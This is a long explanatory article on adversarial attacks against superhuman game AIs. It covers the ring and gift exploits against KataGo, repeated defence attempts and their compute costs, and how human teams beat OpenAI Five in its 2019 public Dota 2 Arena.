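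One of the researchers, a Go expert, went through a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in the upper left that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it played close to the edges and gave KataGo the center. From move 74 on, it spent more than a hundred moves surrounding KataGo's ring, with the help of its apparently dead stones. KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189, and the expert thought that someone who had played for only a few months might have found a way. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it could not avoid losing the ring and the game.

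KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so anyone relying on it would get almost no warning. The adversary's estimates in the same games are less extreme and change more gradually.

### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu suggested an explanation that fits this pattern. The network may count a group's liberties by passing information from each point to its neighbors, layer by layer. In a ring, that information returns to its starting point without being recognized as a repeat, so the network counts the same liberties again and rates the ring as much safer than it is. A commenter in *Go has been un-solved*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that this is broadly right at more than 70%. The commenter points out that such a counting method would be correct in over 99.9%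 of positions, so self-play did little to train the network toward a better one.

Wang and colleagues tested part of this by making minimal changes to positions. In one position from a real game, they broke a ring by changing the color of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect who was winning, which groups could survive or the best next moves. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. In layer 26 of the network, a few of the 256 channels reacted across the entire board to whether the ring was complete. Earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. This is good evidence that the network responds to the ring shape itself, but it does not establish that the network counts liberties twice.

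### How much search helps

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it remained vulnerable at every practical amount of search. The table shows results for the fully trained adversary, which used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Original | 1,000 | 100% |
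| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 50 | 72% |

With ten million visits, a move can take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals. The two longest searches were each tested in only 50 games, so the difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, but the decline from 97.3% is too large to be chance. The games were rarely close. In the examples on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary beat the ten-million-visit version by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost to it by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary gives up most of the board to try to capture the ring, and has little left if the capture fails.

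Suppose KataGo needs to play a move now to save a ring that the adversary can capture eight moves later. A continuation that stops after five moves ends with the ring still on the board, and the network rates the position as safe. The rescue looks like a wasted move, so the search uses its visits on other moves. Only a continuation that reaches the capture, or comes close to it, reveals the danger. More visits help because they let the search look further ahead, but the benefit is limited because the number of possible continuations grows very quickly with each additional move.

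Longer searches improved KataGo's judgment in positions from ten games it had lost at 1,600 visits per move. The Go expert found the last position in each game where KataGo could still have won, and KataGo then searched those positions for longer. It preferred a winning move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, in seven with 250,000 and in eight with 500,000. The win rates alone don't prove that search improves its judgment, because a program that searches more might simply build fewer rings.

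But those ten games came from an earlier adversary, whose training opponents had used at most 256 visits. With further training against longer searches, the adversary learned to set deeper traps. In a sample of 25 games won by the earlier adversary, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 8.4 moves in 25 games that the fully trained adversary won against ten million visits. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and let it search each position with a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

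The table may understate how vulnerable KataGo is at high numbers of visits. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and the expert found that the adversary had held a winning position in five of those nine. It failed to win those five because it predicted KataGo's replies as if KataGo did not search. When the adversary also simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, in two of them with only ten simulated visits.

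### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues tested whether the attack transferred by playing the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it often predicted them incorrectly. These rates are still significant because the best human players almost never beat either program.

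These low rates make the flaw look less widely shared than it is. Kellin Pelrine, the project's Go expert, is an amateur who learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then played it without help from a computer. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, also records six wins in nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits. The comparison with the adversary is rough, because it faced Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits, but the gap is very large. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, who describes themselves as an experienced Go player, offers a likely reason. The adversary had memorized particular sequences for setting up a ring against KataGo, which broke down when another program replied differently, whereas a person who understands the idea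 can adapt it.

Pelrine also played JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the online Go server KGS. He won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere. He then gave it head starts of three, five and nine stones and won each time. A professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any human or machine.

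Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. An attacker can thus study a public program, work out a general idea and use it against a program that nobody outside its developer can inspect. How far this extends is less clear, because the Go programs resemble each other closely in their networks and training. Transfer was limited even between versions of KataGo. The adversary that beat the latest network did poorly against a very early one. The expert attributed a similar result from earlier in training to the early version's habit of playing many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save its groups. (Wu began training KataGo on ring positions in December 2022, so all these results concern networks from before that change or programs that didn't share in it.)

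The cyclic adversary plays Go badly. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. He beat the adversary that used the pass exploit by more than 250 points both times. The adversaries can therefore beat KataGo but lose to a novice whom KataGo would beat. The cyclic adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a beginner's level. It again predicted its opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which put it at a disadvantage against people. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, because the adversary transferred poorly even between versions of KataGo.

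### The attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, tested a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. They trained approximate best responses, which are programs meant to beat a particular opponent, against the replica, which used 800 visits per move. Like Wang and colleagues, they used the victim's policy output to predict its replies and gradually increased the victim's search during training. They report that the best response eventually won around 90% of its games. Wang and colleagues instead read the published graph as showing a 90% win rate against the replica without search and 65% against it with 800 visits.

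This victim also may not have been superhuman. The replica never played people or KataGo, and Wang and colleagues' estimates of its strength range from about the 300th-best human player to slightly better than the best. KataGo with ten million visits is a much stronger victim by any of these estimates.

It is also unclear whether the two teams found different flaws. Gleave, McLean and colleagues treat the exploits as distinct and conclude that AlphaZero's whole approach to training is inherently vulnerable. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of their article notes that an earlier version of the AlphaZero study attributed the exploit to a glitch in how the program evaluated passing at the end of the game, which sounds very much like the pass exploit. If the two exploits are the same, the studies show that a flaw can recur in separately trained programs, but they are weaker evidence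 that such programs have many different flaws.

Timbers and colleagues also compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how the value output was trained. One version won about 77% of the games between them. Best responses trained against each version, without the gradual increase in search, won about 40% of their games against the stronger version and about 20% against the weaker one. Two programs are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer who chose between these two by playing them against each other would have picked the one easier to exploit.

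## Attempts to repair the Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences against the ring flaw, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The flaw had looked fixable because novices can learn to avoid it from a short explanation, and the programs already beat every professional. Several of the researchers who had discovered the flaw worked on the paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

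Researchers had reason to hope the repairs would work better, because Go should be an unusually easy setting in which to make a program robust. An attacker can only place a stone on a legal point or pass, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can alter every pixel. Go is also purely adversarial, and perfect play leaves an opponent nothing to exploit, so strength and robustness need not conflict in Go, though they may in image recognition. KataGo's developers had not designed it with such attacks in mind, so even simple measures might have helped a lot.

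### What counts as robust

Zero exploitability is out of reach in Go, so Tseng and colleagues use three weaker standards.

A program is human-robust if it makes no losing blunders that a person would avoid. The precise definition involves an all-knowing observer who can hand some of the program's moves to a person of ordinary skill, a standard borrowed from patent law. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moment because the person can't know in advance where the program is weak. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky habits. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can happen to foil a ring attack, and beginners lose this protection as they improve.

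Training-compute robustness measures how much computation an attacker needs. For a policy π, it is

R_p(π) = the least computation that trains an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. Dividing by the computation that went into training π gives a relative figure. At p = 50% this should not exceed 1, since anyone who repeats the victim's training gets an opponent of equal strength.

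Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The natural baseline is its improvement against a copy of itself that uses a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the program has a blind spot that more search does not easily correct.

### Seeding self-play with rings

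David Wu, KataGo's developer, made the first repair attempt. Self-play rarely produces rings of stones, so from December 2022 he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the exploit. KataGo then played both sides as usual. When Go players online found other configurations that fooled it, he added those too, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the adversary eventually stopped winning.

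Wang and colleagues responded by training the old adversary further, against KataGo's May 2023 network. It then won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits per move, half its former success rate. One could hope that training KataGo more on rings would remove the weakness.

By December 2023, KataGo had received more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues continued training the adversary against a series of newer networks. The adversary then won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536 visits. They estimate that this network is superhuman at 64 visits. Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the same adversary won 3% of its games at 4,096 visits.

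The researchers then retrained the adversary from May 2023 against the May 2024 network. The retrained adversary won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The retraining took 293 days of computation on one standard graphics processor, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped. It builds larger, more oblong rings than the original did.

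A person would hardly notice the difference. The remedy in each case is to capture the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. That group has few liberties and cannot escape, so amateurs can do this almost every time. All these versions of KataGo therefore fail the test of human robustness, although they had trained on many positions where the outcome depends on recognizing the ring.

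### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an exploit that does not involve rings. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings. The new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after about 6% as much training as that network had received.

The exploit depends on superko, a rule in most versions of Go that forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two of KataGo's stones at once. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but superko forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo offered the two stones. The adversary has arranged the surrounding stones so that the exchange brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. A human player would not offer the two stones. KataGo's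 mistake is even stranger because its input marks the moves that superko forbids, and because it would gain nothing from the exchange even without the rule.

Wu examined the network's raw output and found that its predictions in these positions do not change when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralized. The shape is fairly common in real games, but players usually place the stones in a different order, and the shape does no harm. The choice of superko rule also makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The network could therefore ignore the rule with almost no effect on its results in self-play.

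The gift attack exploits a blind spot only two or three moves deep, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudgment of rings. The adversary's win rate falls steeply once KataGo uses more than about a thousand visits. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had learned to play the ring exploit himself, could reproduce the gift attack when KataGo used one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512. KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to detect what follows, which is hard for a person to arrange.

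After Wu added positions from this attack to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network. It had also won no games against the June 2022 network, even at four visits. Wu found that older networks misjudge the same positions, so this result does not show that the June 2022 network was sound. The adversary apparently could not steer the older networks into those positions.

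### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could devote only a small share of training to rings without risking KataGo's ordinary strength, which most of its users want. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some of that strength. Starting from the June 2022 network, they alternated for nine rounds between training the victim to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the improved victim. During its training, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself.

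Each time, the victim soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its defences against all the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very badly by normal standards, and it stayed vulnerable when it searched very little. The original network won 66% of its games against the final victim, so in practice the gain in robustness came with a slight loss of strength in ordinary play.

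All nine adversaries relied on rings. One tended to use a very large group inside the ring, and others small groups or groups involved in ko, a repeating exchange of single-stone captures. The last adversary, which had trained against opponents using at most 512 visits, settled on a small diamond shape. It beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of the network that Wu had been defending separately.

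For a fairer test, the researchers trained another adversary that had never faced the intermediate victims, because an outside attacker would be able to run the finished program but not its earlier versions. This adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits and was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim.

The adversary also captures rings, but it uses a shape called a bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-line gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the player can connect at the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a ring containing several such joints, surrounds it, and then threatens to cut one of the joints. When the victim connects, as it would in an ordinary game, it fills the ring's last liberty and loses the whole ring. It could have saved the ring by capturing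 any of several stones that the adversary had left exposed.

When the victim used 4,096 visits, however, this adversary won only 4% of its games, and further training did not help. Another adversary, which opens by passing several times, won 91% of its games against 512 visits and 5% against 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits themselves, but searching more than the victim can't be the main reason they succeeded at the lower setting, because they still won more than half their games with 64 visits.

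### Replacing the convolutional network

Another approach is to change the kind of network. Most Go programs have used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from each point and its neighbors, and Wu's explanation of the flaw relies on this local processing. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and lets every patch use information from every other patch within a single layer. If convolution causes the flaw, a program with a transformer should not have it.

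Nobody had yet trained a professional-level Go program of this kind, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it becomes superhuman between 32,768 and 65,536 visits. It reached ninth place on the public Go server KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this opening until their training included hand-picked positions from it.

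The transformer was also vulnerable to rings. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The retrained adversary also worked well against a convolutional network that the researchers had trained for comparison, so it was not relying on a weakness specific to transformers.

A test on an 11-by-11 board suggests that the ring itself causes the transformer's error. In a position that Black should win, the transformer gave White an average winning chance of 79.9% at 512 visits. Changing one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%. The transformer's vulnerability to the original adversary also appeared early in training and increased as more self-play made the program stronger overall.

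Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect self-play instead, because it may produce a way of judging groups that succeeds against copies of the agent but fails badly on rings. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a more general weakness of deep learning, because both types of network learned in much the same way.

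*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers on ring positions from 24 games, and the original adversary's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a considerable improvement, but the test used an old adversary, not one trained against the new network. KataGo's seeded training did even better against the old adversary. As Tseng and colleagues note, the hybrid also learned from games by people and convolutional programs, so the result is weak evidence of what it would learn from self-play.

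### What attacks and defences cost

The table lists the main results. The last column gives the computation used to train the adversary, including the training of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the computation used to train its victim.

| Victim | Adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
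| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 65% / 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring attack | 4,096 / 65,536 | 75% / 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round victim | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 4,096 / 65,536 | 59% / 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round victim | Bamboo-joint attack | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% | 5% |
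| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row differs from Wang and colleagues' figure of 14% because Tseng and colleagues have since raised the estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The transformer's row is misleading because its training took only 563 processor days, very little by KataGo's standards, while training the original adversary alone took 2,223. Adapting that adversary to attack the transformer took another 409 processor days, less than the transformer's own training.

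Everything that went into the nine-round victim came to 28,296 processor days. Of these, 21,681 went into the June 2022 network, which was already superhuman but had no defence against rings. The remaining 6,615 or so are the cost of hardening it:

| Part of the hardening | Processor days |
|---|---|
| Training the original adversary | 2,223 |
| Training the next eight adversaries | 4,109 |
| Retraining the victim against all nine | 282 |

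Retraining took only about 4% of the computation used for hardening, and nearly all the rest went to finding attacks to train against. Over the nine rounds, the attacking side used 5,114 processor days and the defending side 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. These totals include the last adversary, which no victim trained against.

This ratio is consistent with the finding that an attack can take less than 5% as much compute as its victim, because the two figures compare the attack with different things. The 5% figure compares it with the victim's entire training, most of which went into learning to play Go well. The ratio of 18 to 1 compares finding an exploit with learning to stop one that is already known. Stopping a known exploit takes little compute, but a developer has to find it first, and has to find every exploit that matters, whereas an attacker needs only one.

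It is therefore more informative to compare the computing time used for the bamboo-joint attack with that used for hardening alone. The attack took 1,401 processor days, about a fifth of the 6,615 that the researchers had used for hardening. The hardened program still lost most games to the attack at 512 visits, but it lost almost none at 4,096.

An attacker who already has a related exploit may need much less computing time than the table lists. Training the large-ring adversary took 3,671 processor days in total, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. An attacker with that predecessor would have needed only the last 293 days to defeat a network that had trained for another year.

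### How much the defences achieved

These figures give reasonable grounds for optimism. None of the later adversaries did as well against a defended KataGo at 4,096 visits as the original did against an undefended one, even though most had more training. FAR.AI, the nonprofit where several of the researchers work, acknowledges in its summary, *Beyond the Board*, that attacks on the later KataGo had become harder to carry out, but it calls the defences incomplete.

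The attacks also seem to have become narrower. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network builds almost the same shape inside its ring every time, perhaps because many other shapes no longer work. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce this attack against 512 visits, and succeeded only after he made his final threat serve a second purpose. But he needed only three attempts to beat the same network at 4,096 visits with the large-ring attack. He found the transformer the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

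An attack that stalls is uncertain evidence that the victim is secure. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches. The bamboo-joint adversary might have done the same with more training, or might have stayed stuck. The final adversary of the nine rounds shows that the victim still had a flaw at 65,536 visits, whether or not other adversaries could find it. Extra search also helped the victims less against the strongest adversaries than against copies of themselves, so none of the defences provided strong inference-compute robustness.

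Small boards are an exception. The bamboo-joint attack works only on boards of at least 15 by 15, and the gift attack and the last of the nine ring attacks need at least 11 by 11. On an 8-by-8 board, KataGo probably knows most of the best opening lines, so an opponent has much less to exploit. This kind of robustness depends on nearly solving the game, and Tseng and colleagues doubt that AI systems will get that close to perfect performance in complex real-world tasks.

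### Why each repair leaves gaps

Wu thinks the particular ring an adversary builds matters little. In his view, the attack on the transformer and the one that uses bamboo joints are both still ring attacks, and each adversary settles on the first variation that wins. The number of variations is enormous. A ring can be large or small, with or without an eye, and the group inside it can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may also be in a race with a group outside it, and each group can have a different number of liberties.

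Ordinary fights between groups are as varied as rings, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn most of what it needs. Little of what it learns from them applies to rings, and adding one kind of ring to the training teaches it only about that kind and perhaps similar ones.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that fails on rings. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds at least two of them, the eye is usually false, meaning it won't keep the group alive. But a group that forms a ring can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule. This shape, called the two-headed dragon, puzzles people at first too, but they usually pick it up quickly from an explanation.

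Wu says in the same interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some rare combination of features can always be missing from the training examples. Go Magic published the interview around March 2026 but adapted it from an undated podcast, so his assessment may be somewhat older.

Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways forward. One is to find attacks with much less computation, so that a developer can train against many more of them. Judging by the ratio of 18 to 1, most of the savings in computation are there. The other is to replace ordinary self-play with methods that train against a population of strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium, as DeepMind's program DeepNash did for the board game Stratego. They also suggest that a victim program might keep learning while an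 adversary searches for its flaws, which would remove the attacker's advantage of a fixed target. They tested none of these ideas on Go.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a newer adversarial attack on KataGo or a fix for the ring flaw. There also seems to be no comparable study of defences for other strong Go programs, such as Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

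KataGo has adopted transformers since these tests. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and the main training run began switching its self-play to them in late August. The strongest network on the site is now a transformer. These networks are stronger than their predecessors for the same amount of computation, but no one has published a test of them against a newly trained adversary. The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect the change of architecture alone to protect them.

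A well-publicized human victory over KataGo in July 2026 does not settle the matter either. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game and won the next two. But Shin received a two-stone head start, worth roughly 17 points, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, while he had five hours per game plus overtime. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger opening to decide much of the board early, then protected his lead with careful, conventional play.

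## OpenAI Five against the public

Anyone can download KataGo, so researchers could train adversaries against it for as long as their computing budget lasted. OpenAI never released OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, so nearly everything known about its flaws comes from people who played against it. Most of them played over four days in April 2019, when OpenAI let the public play the program to find out whether anyone could exploit it. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of the games, but one team beat it ten times.

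### The game and the program

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and each team defends a base in one corner of a square map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Small units called creeps, which no player controls, walk along the lanes toward the enemy base and attack whatever they meet. Players collect gold to buy items that make their heroes stronger. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

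*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built the program. Five copies of one neural network control the five heroes, and each copy keeps a memory of the game so far. The network chooses an action about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Like the simulated robots, and unlike KataGo, it acts without searching through possible continuations.

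The program played a version of Dota 2 restricted to 17 of the 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once. The program followed handwritten rules when buying items and improving abilities. The hero and item limits also applied to human opponents, which left them much less room to surprise the program. Seventeen heroes allow 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full roster.

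In training, the program played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. The older versions were meant to prevent what OpenAI calls strategy collapse, in which an agent learns to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to handle other opponents. Training favored older versions that the current one had not yet beaten often. Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, but they used the latest policy in matches, and Robinson's theorem covers only the average policy. They also randomly varied the heroes' starting health, speed and equipment. By the time of the public trial, which OpenAI named the Arena, the program had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

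OpenAI Five reacted to new events in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 milliseconds for a person in a simple visual test. Berner and colleagues think people probably take longer during a real game. The program also received all the visible information at once, whereas a person has to move the view around the map and click on things. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit during the Arena, nadipity, a member of OpenAI's team, said that raw reaction time mattered less than the program never being surprised. When both sides were racing for something they expected, the human almost always got there first.

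### Weaknesses before the Arena

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program, which played one-on-one, could beat scripted bots in March 2017 but became confused against people (OpenAI, 2018). It began to beat people once the developers randomized the properties of the units during training. Later a test player found a way to beat it consistently, but started to lose after the developers increased the randomization. This fix was broader than the ones for KataGo because it varied the conditions of the game instead of adding examples of one known attack. It evidently still left weaknesses, since OpenAI (2019) wrote when announcing the Arena that it had known the one-on-one program would be exploitable through clever strategies.

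The five-hero program lost several games in August 2018. It won a public match against a team of mostly former professionals but lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately chosen bad heroes for it. A few days later it lost two of three private games to Team Secret, a professional team. At The International, the game's world championship, it lost to paiN Gaming, a Brazilian team, and to a group of Chinese star players. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reports that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. OpenAI had changed an important rule only six days before, replacing each hero's own invulnerable delivery unit with a single vulnerable one for the team, but it didn't blame the losses on this. The Wire's *DotA Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* reports that the program's heroes seemed to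 avoid splitting up, which teams often have to do because the map is so large.

OpenAI then kept training the program until it had used eight times as much computation. From October 2018 to April 2019 it won all 12 of its recorded games against professional teams, the last two against OG, the reigning world champions. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose heroes such as Riki, who can turn invisible, to exploit the program's supposed weaknesses. OG player Johan Sundstein told The Register (2019) that the team had thought it needed to split the bots up and exploit them. OG lost the first game in 38 minutes and the second in 21. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) attributes the program's win mostly to correct split-second decisions in fights.

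A commenter in the Reddit session pointed out that OpenAI Five couldn't see Fissure, an ability that raises a barrier across the ground, and detected it only when a hero failed to move as expected. One of OpenAI's developers agreed and said the team had inevitably missed some kinds of information. The network never received the barrier's position, so more self-play could only have taught it to react after a hero ran into the barrier. KataGo, by contrast, does receive the positions of the rings it misjudges.

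Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, thought the program could still learn to handle invisibility, whereas its handwritten parts would stay weak however long it trained. The developers also reported that the program was unexpectedly bad at placing wards, items that let a team watch an area of the map and, in some forms, reveal invisible heroes.

### Four days open to the public

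Berner and colleagues ran the Arena to learn whether the public could consistently exploit the program with creative or unfamiliar play, which one victory over the champions could not show. Irpan (2019), a researcher writing just after the OG match, predicted in *OpenAI Finals* that someone would find a "cheese strategy", players' slang for a trick that wins against an unprepared opponent. The players knew they were facing OpenAI Five, whereas DeepMind later had AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, play the public anonymously.

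From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI Five played 3,193 teams in 7,257 competitive games and won 7,215 of them. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42. OpenAI's count of wins includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, some right after an unfavorable choice of heroes. Counting these as wins makes sense if the people who quit were losing, as most probably were. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, and its loss rate rises from 0.6% to 1.0%.

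The program did not learn from these games. OpenAI had exported a fixed copy of the network a few days earlier, so every team faced the same opponent. A team that found a tactic that worked could repeat it, as WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* observes. But unlike the attackers of the robots and Go programs, the players had no copy to practice on after the weekend.

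Humans first won after 459 games, a little over six hours in, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and mentions allegations of cheating on the human side without giving details. GamesBeat reports that 115 people won at least once, with an average matchmaking rating of 6,500. OpenAI had put a rating of 5,500 in the 99th percentile the year before, so the winners were mostly very strong players.

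GamesBeat also gives the winning teams' overall success rate, 24%. Since they won 42 games, they must have played about 175, which allows a rough breakdown of the results:

| Teams | Number of teams | Games played | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with ten wins | 1 | At least 10 | 10 |
| Other teams that won | 28 | At most about 165 | 32 |
| Teams that never won | 3,164 | About 7,080 | 0 |

The 28 other winning teams won 32 games in total, four more than one each, so at least 24 of them won exactly once and at most two can have won three times. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) says that three other teams each won three games in a row, but that would take six extra wins.

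### The team that won ten games

GamesBeat, Engadget and ONE Esports all report the ten wins, but none names the team. Berner and colleagues give the Arena's totals without describing how anyone won. ONE Esports gives the most detailed account of the method, but the account is short, and the site does not say whether it comes from the players or from recordings of the games.

According to that account, the team avoided fighting the program's heroes as a group. Its players spread out over the three lanes and attacked buildings in several places at once, a strategy known as split-pushing. They also killed the program's creeps before these reached the human base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby, so even a strong group of heroes could not easily break in. When the program sent heroes to ambush them, the players turned invisible and escaped. They had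 bought items that do extra damage to buildings, and they quickly destroyed the Ancient once it was exposed, because the program was slow to defend it.

This would have been a sensible way to attack an agent trained by self-play. OpenAI Five was extremely good at coordinated group fights, and it trained against copies of itself that were good at them too. Berner and colleagues report that early in training it fell far behind when an enemy avoided fights at the start of the game, though later versions adapted. At one stage its heroes all crowded into a single lane and fought whoever came along. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving, but a later experiment suggested this had made little difference. One developer said in the Reddit session that the program greatly underestimated how well a five-hero attack would work against people, because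 it had only ever played itself.

The idea of splitting up was public. OG had tried something like it the week before, and participants in the Reddit session listed split-pushing among the program's weaknesses while the Arena was still running. Players compared notes on Reddit and Discord, a chat service. If knowing the idea had been enough, many teams should have started to win repeatedly, but at most four others won more than once. The rate of first wins didn't rise much either. WIN.gg reports that three teams had won after the first 1,000 games. The other 26 first won in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four per 1,000, and with numbers this small the difference could easily be chance.

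There is slight evidence that success depended on particular players. The 29 winning teams of five had 145 places, but only 115 people won, so some of them probably won with more than one team. They may have taken the method from one team to another, or strong players may have regrouped.

Kellin Pelrine, who beat several Go programs with the ring exploit, is an amateur. Split-pushing against OpenAI Five, by contrast, apparently worked only for people who played Dota 2 very well, since they had to survive alone against heroes that rarely missed a chance to kill them. But Pelrine could study a trained adversary's games and take as much time as he wanted, while the Arena's players had a long weekend.

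### Two readings of a 0.6% loss rate

Brockman told GamesBeat that the whole internet had tried to break OpenAI Five and that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots. The results support him on that point. Thousands of teams played, many of them looking for tricks, and the great majority never won a game. An agent that collapsed whenever an opponent did something odd would have lost far more often. This record is good evidence that OpenAI Five was robust against what people are likely to try in their first few games.

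Occasional lapses by the program are unlikely to explain the team's ten wins. If every team had a 0.6% chance of winning each game, almost certainly no team would win ten. ONE Esports describes the wins as a streak. The winning teams won 24% of their games on average, and even a team with that win rate would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning ten in a row. This team must have been able to beat the program most of the time during the streak. That suggests a repeatable method, though exceptional skill could explain part of it. OG's defeat makes skill alone a less likely explanation, but OG played only two games and could not refine its plan over several days.

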